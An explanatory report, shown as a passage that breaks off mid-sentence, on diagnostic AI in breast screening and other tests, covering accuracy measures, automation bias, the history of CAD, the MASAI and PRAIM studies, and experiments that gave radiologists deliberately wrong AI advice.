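# AI that reads medical images and blood tests: safety, clinician deference and the patient's right to refuse

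## What the AI does when it reads a scan, a slide or a blood test

Diagnostic AI is software that detects, scores or classifies signs of disease in medical images or laboratory data. Developers usually build it with machine learning. They run a program over many past images with known outcomes and adjust it until its output matches those outcomes, rather than writing rules for what a tumour looks like. Given a new image, the program returns a number, a mark on the picture or a category such as "low risk". A clinician usually makes the final decision. Doctors, regulators and patients still have to settle how to test such software, how far a clinician should rely on it, and whether a patient may refuse it.

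### One mammogram, from the X-ray to the letter

The possible roles for AI are clearest in breast screening. A radiographer takes X-ray pictures of the breasts (mammograms), which go into a queue called the worklist. In most organised European programmes, two radiologists then read each set, according to *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*. This is called double reading, and each clinician who interprets the images is called a reader. If the readers disagree, or if both see something suspicious, the case usually goes to a consensus meeting or a further reader for a decision.

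In Britain the woman usually gets a letter within two weeks, according to the NHS's *Your breast screening results*. The letter either reports no sign of cancer or asks her back for further tests (a recall), such as another mammogram, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy (a small sample of tissue). In Northern Ireland about four women in every 100 are recalled, according to nidirect's *Breast screening process and getting your results*, and most women who have further tests do not have cancer.

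Double reading catches more cancers than single reading but takes twice the work, and radiologists are scarce. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the UK's shortfall of consultants at 32%. Much of the interest in AI comes from this shortage.

The worklist is the earliest place for AI on this path. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow* (2026), Chung, Davis and colleagues ran a program named Mirai on new mammograms at an American safety-net clinic, which treats patients whether or not they can pay. The program estimated each woman's risk of cancer within a year. On the study's enrolment days, the clinic offered women in the top 10% an immediate reading and, where necessary, further tests the same day. A radiologist still reads every woman's mammogram, so a wrong score changes how long she waits.

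Once a radiologist opens the images, software can mark suspicious areas, but the radiologist still makes the whole decision. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with about a million screening examinations, but only two of the studies tested this use. In those two, radiologists who saw the marks found 31% more cancers, with a margin of uncertainty from 10% fewer to 91% more.

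A single score for the whole examination can be used for triage, to decide which cases readers see first or how many readers see each one. In one group of EDITH, a British trial that plans to include 660,000 women, one expert checks the low-scoring mammograms and two check the high-scoring ones, according to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026). In the triage studies that Sossavi and colleagues pooled, cancer detection held steady, recalls fell by 11% and the number of first readings fell by 44–70%. But most of those studies were simulations that combined the software's scores for old mammograms with decisions radiologists had made years earlier without seeing any score, so they don't measure how seeing the score affects a radiologist's decisions.

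AI can also replace one of the two readers. The service then needs a rule for cases where the software and the remaining radiologist disagree. In most studies, these cases go to another radiologist. Another rule skips that step and recalls every woman flagged by either the software or the radiologist. In a German simulation, that rule could raise the recall rate from 13.4% to as much as 25.5% without finding any more cancers. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which kept both human readers and added the software after them. When only the software favoured recall, two or three senior readers reviewed the case.

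AI has the largest role when it reads a scan without a human. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), researchers in Spain tested a partly automatic system on 31,301 women. Mammograms that the software classed as low risk counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The team ran ordinary double reading on the same women in parallel. The AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for ordinary double reading. But it also recalled 14.8% more women, so it failed the researchers' standard for recalls.

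Deference means that a clinician follows the AI's output instead of their own judgment. It can happen in only some of these roles. A radiologist who never sees an image makes no judgment about it, and one who sees the AI's marks before forming a view has no independent judgment to compare them with.

### Slides, blood samples and ultrasound

Pathologists examine thin slices of stained tissue under a microscope or on a screen. Software can put urgent slides first, outline a suspicious region or count dividing cells. It can also estimate quantities. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) gave pathology experts an AI estimate of the percentage of tumour cells in a piece of tissue. Such an estimate is rarely just right or wrong, because it can be off by five percentage points or by thirty.

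AI's roles in blood testing look less like reading. Some laboratory software sorts pictures of blood cells by type, and a laboratory scientist confirms or corrects the sorting. Other software combines blood results with the rest of a patient's record into a risk score. Hospitals use such scores to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The system alerts staff when a patient's score rises above a chosen level. These alerts are used to triage patients on a ward, much as other software triages images in a queue.

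*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* (Elnaeem, 2026) describes ultrasound software that guides the operator's hand before there is an image to read, measures a fetus or the heart's pumping, classifies lesions and drafts the report. A faulty automatic measurement looks as plausible as a correct one, so Elnaeem wants the operator to check where the software placed its measuring points before the number enters the report.

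### Measuring accuracy

The table shows an invented screening round of 1,000 women, 8 of whom have cancer.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 6 | 34 | 40 |
| Cleared | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

The proportions are realistic. NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026) reports that England's programme found 9.0 cancers per 1,000 women in 2024/25. The recall rate in Northern Ireland is 40 per 1,000.

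Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly identifies, here 6 of 8, or 75%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears, here 958 of 992, or 96.6%. Positive predictive value is the share of positive results that are correct, here 6 of 40, or 15%. Most of a good test's positive results can be wrong because healthy women far outnumber women with cancer. If 80 of the 1,000 women had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 66%.

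The two women with missed cancers get a letter that reports no sign of disease. If a doctor diagnoses the cancer before the next screening, it is called an interval cancer. Trials count these cases because nobody can tell on the day of the letter whether an all-clear is wrong. An interval cancer does not prove that a reader made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms behind 119 interval cancers in Switzerland. They found visible signs in 37 (31%) and none in the other 82, even in hindsight. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* similarly estimates that readers could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers at the earlier screening.

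Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold, the score above which the software counts a case as suspicious. A Danish simulation in the review by Sossavi and colleagues replaced one of two readers with the same program at two different settings. At the more sensitive setting, screening found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of the women. At the stricter setting, it found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%. Two human readers had found 5.74 per 1,000 and recalled 2.70%.

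To compare programs without fixing a threshold, researchers use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a pooled AUC of about 0.89 for mammography software working alone, but the plausible range for a new setting runs from 0.73, a mediocre result, to 0.96, a strong one. A hospital can't tell from the published average where in that range its own software will fall, so the system needs validation, a test against a trusted reference, before anyone relies on it.

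### Following the AI, rightly and wrongly

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. A radiologist who stops searching the images independently after the software has been right all week shows this bias, even if no patient has been harmed yet.

Rosbach and colleagues distinguish two forms that the harm then takes. In an omission error, the clinician misses a finding that the AI did not flag. For example, the software leaves a mammogram unmarked, and the radiologist clears it despite a small visible lump. In a commission error, the clinician acts on a wrong suggestion from the AI, as when the software marks a harmless fold of tissue and the radiologist recalls the woman, although her earlier mammograms show the same fold, unchanged.

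Anchoring is different, because the clinician need not accept the AI's answer at all. It means giving too much weight to a piece of information seen early. Suppose a pathologist would have put the tumour cells in a sample at 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50%. Researchers express the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − own first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − own first estimate)

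Suppose a pathologist first estimates the share at 40%, sees the AI's figure of 60%, and settles on 50%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a gap of 20, so the weight given to the AI's advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the pathologist ignored the AI, and 1 means that the pathologist adopted its figure. If the true share is 40%, the AI has led the pathologist away from a correct estimate. If it is 60%, the AI has halved the error. The weight is 0.5 in both cases, so it cannot by itself show that anyone made a mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards honest, independent advice is generally rational, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way.

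The risk of deferring to the software also differs between all-clears and recalls. Suppose the invented table describes software working alone. Of its 960 all-clears, 958 are correct, so a radiologist who accepted them all would be wrong twice. Overruling them at random would do far more harm. But a radiologist could also stop looking at the scans altogether and go a long time without noticing any consequence. A second look is much more useful for recalls, since 34 of the 40 are false alarms.

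Doctors can also do worse by ignoring good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, no real difference, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Those physicians would have done better by deferring more, although this was only one trial and it used written cases, not images. In colonoscopy, by contrast, doctors did better with software that flags possible growths in the bowel on live video. In a trial with 685 patients, they detected precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

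So deference is an error only when the AI is wrong and the clinician could have known. If a tumour left no visible trace on the mammogram, as with most of the Swiss interval cancers, the radiologist who agreed with the software's all-clear did nothing wrong. Whether a clinician could have known is hard to judge afterwards, because a reviewer who knows that a cancer followed will look harder than a radiologist working through a list of scans. Experiments avoid this problem by giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice on cases with known answers.

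Sánchez proposes a standard of "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms a view first, treats the AI's output as one item of evidence and checks any disagreement. Sánchez presents this as an ideal, not a description of how clinicians behave. It is also hard to meet when the AI's marks are on the screen from the start.

### Three things a patient might refuse

A patient who says "no AI" could mean at least three things. She may not want software to read her scan, slide or blood test. She may not want anyone to use her data to develop or study AI, for instance by training a program on her mammogram. Or she may not want her doctor to use AI to write notes or letters.

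Refusing to share health data and refusing AI are different choices in practice. The National Data Opt-out lets patients in England keep their health records out of research and planning. The University of Warwick tells participants that if a woman who has registered for it attends an EDITH screening centre, AI may still be applied to her mammogram. The trial only leaves her data out of its results. If she doesn't want AI used on her images, she has to tell the screening centre separately.

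The third kind of AI is the one a patient is most likely to meet in an ordinary consultation. More than 81% of American physicians now use AI in their practices, according to an American Medical Association survey covered in AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*. They most often use it to summarise research and write documentation, so the figure is weak evidence of how many use it for diagnosis. What follows covers only the first refusal, that of AI reading one's own test.

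### How common diagnostic AI is

The fullest count comes from the United Kingdom, where the heads of all radiology departments answered a Royal College of Radiologists survey that opened in September 2025. The college's announcement, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, reports that 75% of departments used AI, up from 69% in 2024. In the survey, 58% of departments used it to interpret images, 26% to put urgent scans first, and 11% to draft reports. Most departments that used AI for interpretation saw no change in workload, while 13% reported less work and 15% more. One radiologist complained that stroke software slowed reporting because its output needed checking and was often wrong.

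American figures are less complete. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had authorised 1,524 AI tools by July 1, 2026, including 1,164 for radiology, according to *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?*. These tools are on the market, but the same article describes their clinical adoption as limited. In a survey of 215 members of the Society of Breast Imaging, about 47% had adopted AI for detecting breast cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice*.

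In the World Health Organization's European region, 32 countries (64%) use AI-assisted diagnostics, according to WHO/Europe. Nearly three quarters of European Union countries do, according to UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, which summarises data from June 2024 to March 2025. A country can be counted even if it uses AI very little, so these figures are weak evidence about what happens to a given patient. Use also differs by specialty. In *Global perspectives of ophthalmologists on artificial intelligence adoption in clinical practice*, only 7.2% of the eye doctors surveyed used AI regularly. None of these surveys measured the share of scans, slides or blood samples that AI helps to read, and even a British department that has AI may use it on only one kind of scan.

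## Breast screening: older detection software and the MASAI trial

American radiologists have had software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms since 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD). The program searched a digital copy of the X-ray for possible tumours and specks of calcium and marked each one. The radiologist then decided whether any marked spot needed further tests. CAD did not sort women by risk or change how many people read the images. It reached most American women before anyone had good evidence of its effect in ordinary clinics.

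### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

In 2001 radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year.

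The early evidence for CAD came from laboratories, where researchers ran the programs on selected mammograms and counted how many known cancers the programs marked. The counts were high, but they were a poor guide to clinical benefit because radiologists already find most cancers without help and, in a clinic, also have to dismiss the false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that under the most optimistic estimate, a 20% gain in sensitivity, CAD would lead to one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. To find it, radiologists would have to pick out the one useful mark from 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

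In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. Seven of the facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002. Afterwards their specificity fell by three percentage points, which meant about 30 more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and their biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose a little, but the facilities saw only 156 cancers while using CAD, so the rise could easily be due to chance. Critics objected that radiologists had used CAD on only 7% of the mammograms, and that different radiologists had read with and without it, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. They also suspected that the radiologists had needed more time to get used to the software.

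Lehman and colleagues could answer most of this. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. About four fifths of the mammograms were read with CAD. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. They also looked separately at 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD.

| Comparison | Sensitivity without CAD | Sensitivity with CAD | Specificity without CAD | Specificity with CAD |
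|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before and after adopting CAD, 1998–2002 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| All 271 radiologists, 2003–2009 | 87.3% | 85.3% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| The 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

The extra false alarms seen in the earlier study did not recur, but there was no benefit either. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations both with and without CAD. The bottom row is worrying because the same radiologists missed more cancers with the software than without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup and the mammograms were not randomly assigned to be read with or without CAD. Radiologists may, for instance, have used it more on difficult images.

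CAD did better as a substitute for a second reader. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* reported in 2008 that, in a large European trial, one reader using CAD did about as well as two readers without it. This doesn't contradict the American results, because a program that adds nothing measurable to one reader can still appear to match a second reader who adds only a little. What the software is compared with therefore matters a great deal when interpreting any screening trial, including the Swedish one.

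### Cancers the software had not marked

Errors by detection software may lead radiologists to miss more cancers than they would without it. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, the British researchers Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which contained cancer, along with CAD output. They had chosen the cases so that the output was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers judged the same cases without it. On average, the readers with CAD had lower sensitivity, and the gap was widest for the cancers that CAD had failed to mark properly.

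The natural explanation is that readers took an unmarked area to mean that nothing was there, but the experiment is only moderately strong evidence for this. The team recruited the second group to explain unexpected results from the first, so differences between the groups may account for part of the gap. The software also failed on far more cancers than it normally would in a clinic. The result suggests that readers can make omission errors of this kind, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

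The same group also worked on data from a larger British study, in which a standard analysis had found that CAD made no net difference to detection. A closer analysis found both gains and losses, depending on how sensitive the reader was and how difficult the case was, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*. An average effect near zero can therefore mean that a program does nothing, or that it helps some patients and harms others. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) addresses how to distinguish decisions that the software improved from those it made worse.

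These findings come from studies of software from the 1990s and 2000s. Current programs use neural networks trained on large collections of images and can rank whole examinations as well as mark spots, so their accuracy has to be tested separately. The British finding may still apply, because it concerned how human readers behave when the software marks nothing.

### How the Swedish trial used AI

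Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in detail in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

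In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10, so nearly all women in the AI group had a single human reader. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as "extra-high risk", and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

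For scores of 8 and above, Transpara could also mark suspicious areas. The radiologists were to read the images first and switch the marks on at the end. However, they could see the overall score before forming an independent view, because it appeared both in the worklist and on the screen beside the images.

The researchers wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Earlier research had suggested that people searching for something rare tend to miss it when it appears, and cancer is rare in screening. Radiologists who know that a batch of mammograms is high-risk may search harder and miss less, and they may be less inclined to recall women for harmless findings when they know a batch is low-risk. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". They were deliberately using the tendency that the British group had worried about, and their approach depends on the score being right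 often enough.

The design avoided some weaknesses of the American studies. The same 16 radiologists read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the results cannot be due to a difference in skill between two sets of readers. However, the radiologists knew which group they were reading.

Women learned of the trial from their invitation letter and text reminders, and could opt out when they came for screening. The Swedish ethics authority waived written consent. Of 106,106 women who attended, 172 (0.2%) declined and received standard double reading. This low refusal rate is weak evidence that the others approved of AI, because a woman who had skimmed the letter would have been enrolled by default.

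### More cancers with fewer readings

The table combines screening results from Hernström and colleagues with two-year follow-up results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
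|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects that fit the data) of 9% to 51%. Radiologists using AI recalled 83 more women than those in the control group but had only seven more false alarms. CAD's results in American clinics were much worse.

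Reading workload, measured in readings rather than hours, fell by 44%, almost entirely because the rule was to give most examinations one reader instead of two. Radiologists still had to meet about difficult cases, and did so about as often in both groups (2,023 and 1,958 times).

The advantage grew during the trial. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that Sánchez notes fell just short of statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software, and perhaps came to trust it more as recalled women turned out to have cancer. If so, part of the benefit came from growing deference. The detection rate doesn't show whether the same trust also made them less alert when reading low-scoring mammograms.

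### Interval cancers and the 20% margin

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers rather than the number of cancers found at screening. The researchers mainly wanted to know whether screening would miss more cancers when most women's mammograms had only one human reader. After waiting for interval cancers to appear, they counted 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of these rates is 0.88, which is the source of the often-repeated claim of a 12% reduction.

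The difference is only 11 women out of nearly 106,000. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are consistent with a true effect anywhere between 35% fewer interval cancers and 18% more. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 41% of such trials.

MASAI could nonetheless succeed, because it was a non-inferiority trial. In such a trial researchers decide how much worse a new method may be and still count as acceptable, usually because it has some other advantage. Here the advantage was the saving in radiologists' time, and the margin was 20%. The two possible conclusions have different requirements:

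- To show that AI-supported screening is not unacceptably worse, the whole confidence interval must lie below 1.20. It does, since its upper end is 1.18.
- To show that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers, the whole interval must lie below 1.00. It does not.

A trial with a ratio of exactly 1.00 and an interval from 0.85 to 1.17 would have passed the same test with no reduction. So interval cancers were 12% lower among these women, but the trial did not establish that the software caused the reduction. News coverage often left this distinction unclear. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* opens by reporting that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, though it later calls the result non-inferior. An expert panel calls the reduction nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

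The margin is also a value judgment. Twenty per cent of the control group's rate is about 0.35 per 1,000, or one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. A screening service that can't find enough radiologists may consider that risk reasonable. Someone who considers it too high can accept all the trial's results and still reject the conclusion that the new method is good enough.

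The interval cancers in the AI group also looked somewhat less dangerous. There were 75 invasive ones, compared with 89 in the control group, and 38 larger than two centimetres, compared with 48. Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and the numbers are too small to support much more than that.

### Where the extra cancers came from

The gain in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. It seems to prove what the interval cancers could not, but it needs some care. The trial could count only the cancers that someone diagnosed, at screening or in the following two years:

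AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 338 ÷ 420 = 80.5%

Control group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 262 ÷ 355 = 73.8%

Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer, yet 65 more were diagnosed in the AI group. Some of that difference may be luck, but the rest is probably cancers that standard reading would have found only at a later screening round, or never. Measured sensitivity rises by the same amount whether an extra cancer is a dangerous one found a round earlier, which is the purpose of screening, or one that would never have caused symptoms. Finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, and it exposes a woman to treatment she did not need.

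The types of cancer give some support to each reading. Of the 53 additional invasive cancers, 33 were grade I, which looks least aggressive under the microscope. But screening with AI also found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 without it. It found no more low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts and a common worry in debates about overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report that 73 women in the AI group and 76 in the control group had cancer at stage 2 or beyond, so nearly all of the extra cancers were early ones.

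If AI mostly found dangerous cancers sooner, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in the next screening round, and fewer advanced ones. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto that the team plans to study this.

### Good results overall, deference in single cases

The detection rate and the interval cancers don't show how radiologists behaved when the software was wrong. An invented example shows why. Of 100 women with cancer, the software gives 85 a high score and 15 a low score. The table shows how many of the cancers the radiologists find under three assumptions.

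| | High-scoring cancers found (of 85) | Low-scoring cancers found (of 15) | All cancers found (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 65 | 9 | 74 |
| Software helps, no deference to low scores | 72 | 9 | 81 |
| Software helps more, readers defer to low scores | 77 | 4 | 81 |

The totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI. In the bottom row, radiologists using the software miss cancers in five women that they would have found without it. Twelve other women gain, so screening improves overall. A trial that counts only totals cannot distinguish the bottom row from the middle one. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the same trade-off with older software, a gain for certain patients and damage for others.

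A health service might reasonably choose the bottom row over no software. Getting the extra 12 without losing the 5 would be better, but the service can only try to do that if it knows about the loss.

Radiologists in the MASAI trial did not follow the software's alarms blindly. They were instructed to recall all women whom Transpara flagged as extra-high risk, except for obvious false alarms, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Some of the alarms they overruled may have been right, so the low recall rate does not prove that they judged each case well.

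There is no such evidence for low scores. Overruling an alarm leaves a disagreement in the record, but when a radiologist clears a low-scoring mammogram, the record looks the same whether they searched it carefully or hardly at all. An error is also more serious with a low score than with a high one, because no second reader will see the images.

As Lång explained to Allegretto, the team can investigate this by running the same software on the control group's old mammograms and comparing how often radiologists found low-scoring cancers with and without seeing the score. But low-scoring women had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group, so a lower detection rate in the AI group could come from deference, the missing second reader or both. Experiments with deliberately wrong AI advice can separate these causes, though they are less realistic.

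### Other women, other software

MASAI tested one version of one program on images from one manufacturer's machines. Most of the 16 radiologists were very experienced, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Sweden also recalls few women. The recall rate in MASAI was about 2%, compared with roughly 9% in the American clinics that Lehman and colleagues studied, so the software could affect false alarms quite differently in an American service. The researchers did not record ethnicity, so they can't say whether the software worked equally well across ethnic groups. Up to 35% of the women eligible for screening where the trial took place have an immigrant background.

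The results within the Swedish population are more reassuring. Gommers and colleagues found a consistent gain in sensitivity across ages and levels of breast density. The gain held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

Software also changes after a trial ends. Norwegian researchers compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. Each version gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so under the MASAI rule more than half of them would have gone to a single reader. Services that adopt a newer version can't assume their results will match the trial's. Many Swedish regions have already started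 to use AI in screening, according to Lund University.

MASAI also did not measure deaths from breast cancer, which screening exists to prevent. Interval cancers are a sensible substitute, since they tend to be aggressive and appear within two years. But a small change in their number does not establish a change in deaths.

### PRAIM and other prospective studies

In January 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to Allegretto. The largest comparison from routine practice is PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. German screening kept its two readers, so PRAIM tested AI as an addition to double reading, not as a replacement for one reader. According to figures cited in *European Cancer Prevention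 Organization on cancer screening*, radiologists found about 18% more cancers with AI, and the positive predictive value of a recall was about 20% higher.

This result, from another country and different software, agrees with MASAI on the main point. It is weaker evidence of cause because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. If they used it more for certain kinds of mammogram, the two groups of women would have differed, and statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. The same panel cites another non-randomised study with 17% more cancers found, 32% fewer false alarms and 34% less reading.

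ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, and a Hungarian study of 15,953 women used AI more independently and found only 4–5% more cancers than double reading, compared with 29% in MASAI. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the ScreenTrustCAD radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and that a high AI score could send a case to the consensus meeting even if neither of them had found anything suspicious. The radiologists therefore could not defer to the AI during the first reading.

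Hernström and colleagues think the difference may be due partly to the software and partly to MASAI's radiologists seeing the scores and marks while they read. If the second explanation is right, hiding the AI's output to protect radiologists' independent judgment would also cause them to miss some of the cancers that the output helps them find. No study has yet compared showing and hiding the output with the same software and readers, so nobody knows how many cancers would be missed.

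## Experiments in which radiologists were given wrong AI advice

In ordinary screening, few of the software's errors are identified, and often only after years of follow-up. Researchers therefore make up wrong advice, or collect mammograms that a real program misread, and ask radiologists to read the images outside the clinic.

### Cologne: invented advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what looked like a new AI system, but the researchers had chosen its answers themselves. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from a normal result to strong suspicion of cancer and helps decide the woman's follow-up care. The suggested category was correct for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and wrong for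 12 of the next 40.

The group sizes and experience in the table come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Average experience with mammography | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

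The two columns describe different mammograms, so they don't show accuracy before and after wrong advice, although news reports usually say that it "fell" from about 80% to these lower figures. The radiologists never read any of the mammograms without the supposed AI, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly alone. If the least experienced group would have rated 60% of both sets correctly alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 40 percentage points and right advice raised it by about 20. If the 12 were harder than the rest and the group would have rated only 40% of them correctly, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 points.

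Correct advice probably raised the scores in the first column. Radiologists with five months of experience did almost as well as those with 11 years, which would be odd if everyone had relied on their own reading. The least experienced group's median rating was 9 out of 10 for the system's accuracy and 2 for their own skill.

All three groups saw the same 12 wrong suggestions, so the difficulty of the images can't explain why the most experienced radiologists did better on them. They may have been better readers, but they also relied less on the system. When it suggested too high a category, the least experienced group scored 4.0 on the researchers' measure of bias, the middle group 2.4 and the most experienced 1.2. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice sways radiologists at every level of experience, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much.

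A wrong category does not always harm the patient. Moving a mammogram between two benign categories may change nothing, while moving it from "probably benign" to "suspicious" can lead to a biopsy. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written reports of 15 invented breast cases, some with a misleading AI estimate of cancer risk. The misleading estimates worsened the trainees' decisions about what to do next more than their choice of BI-RADS category.

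### Nottingham: cancers that a real program missed

In July 2026 the journal *Radiology* published an experiment that had both a commercial program and an unaided baseline. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), a short account of the same work, describes how ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, first read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a program from Lunit, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

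The researchers picked cases on which the program was often wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 of them and marked something harmless in another 14. In the remaining cases it had correctly marked 26 cancers and left six normal mammograms unmarked.

On the 14 cancers the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of them alone and five or six with the program. The cancers were the same both times, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop, although it could in Cologne.

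The readers also searched these images a little less. Their eyes settled on a new spot 0.44 times a second with the program and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% seems too small to explain why they missed nearly half the cancers they had found before. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

On the 14 cases with only false marks, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, even though marks on harmless tissue might be expected to prompt more recalls. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these normal mammograms. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman when they read it without the program, and two did when they could see its marks. The program had marked three regions, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. A score of 35 out of 100 may well have reassured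 them, since it also means that the program rated cancer as unlikely.

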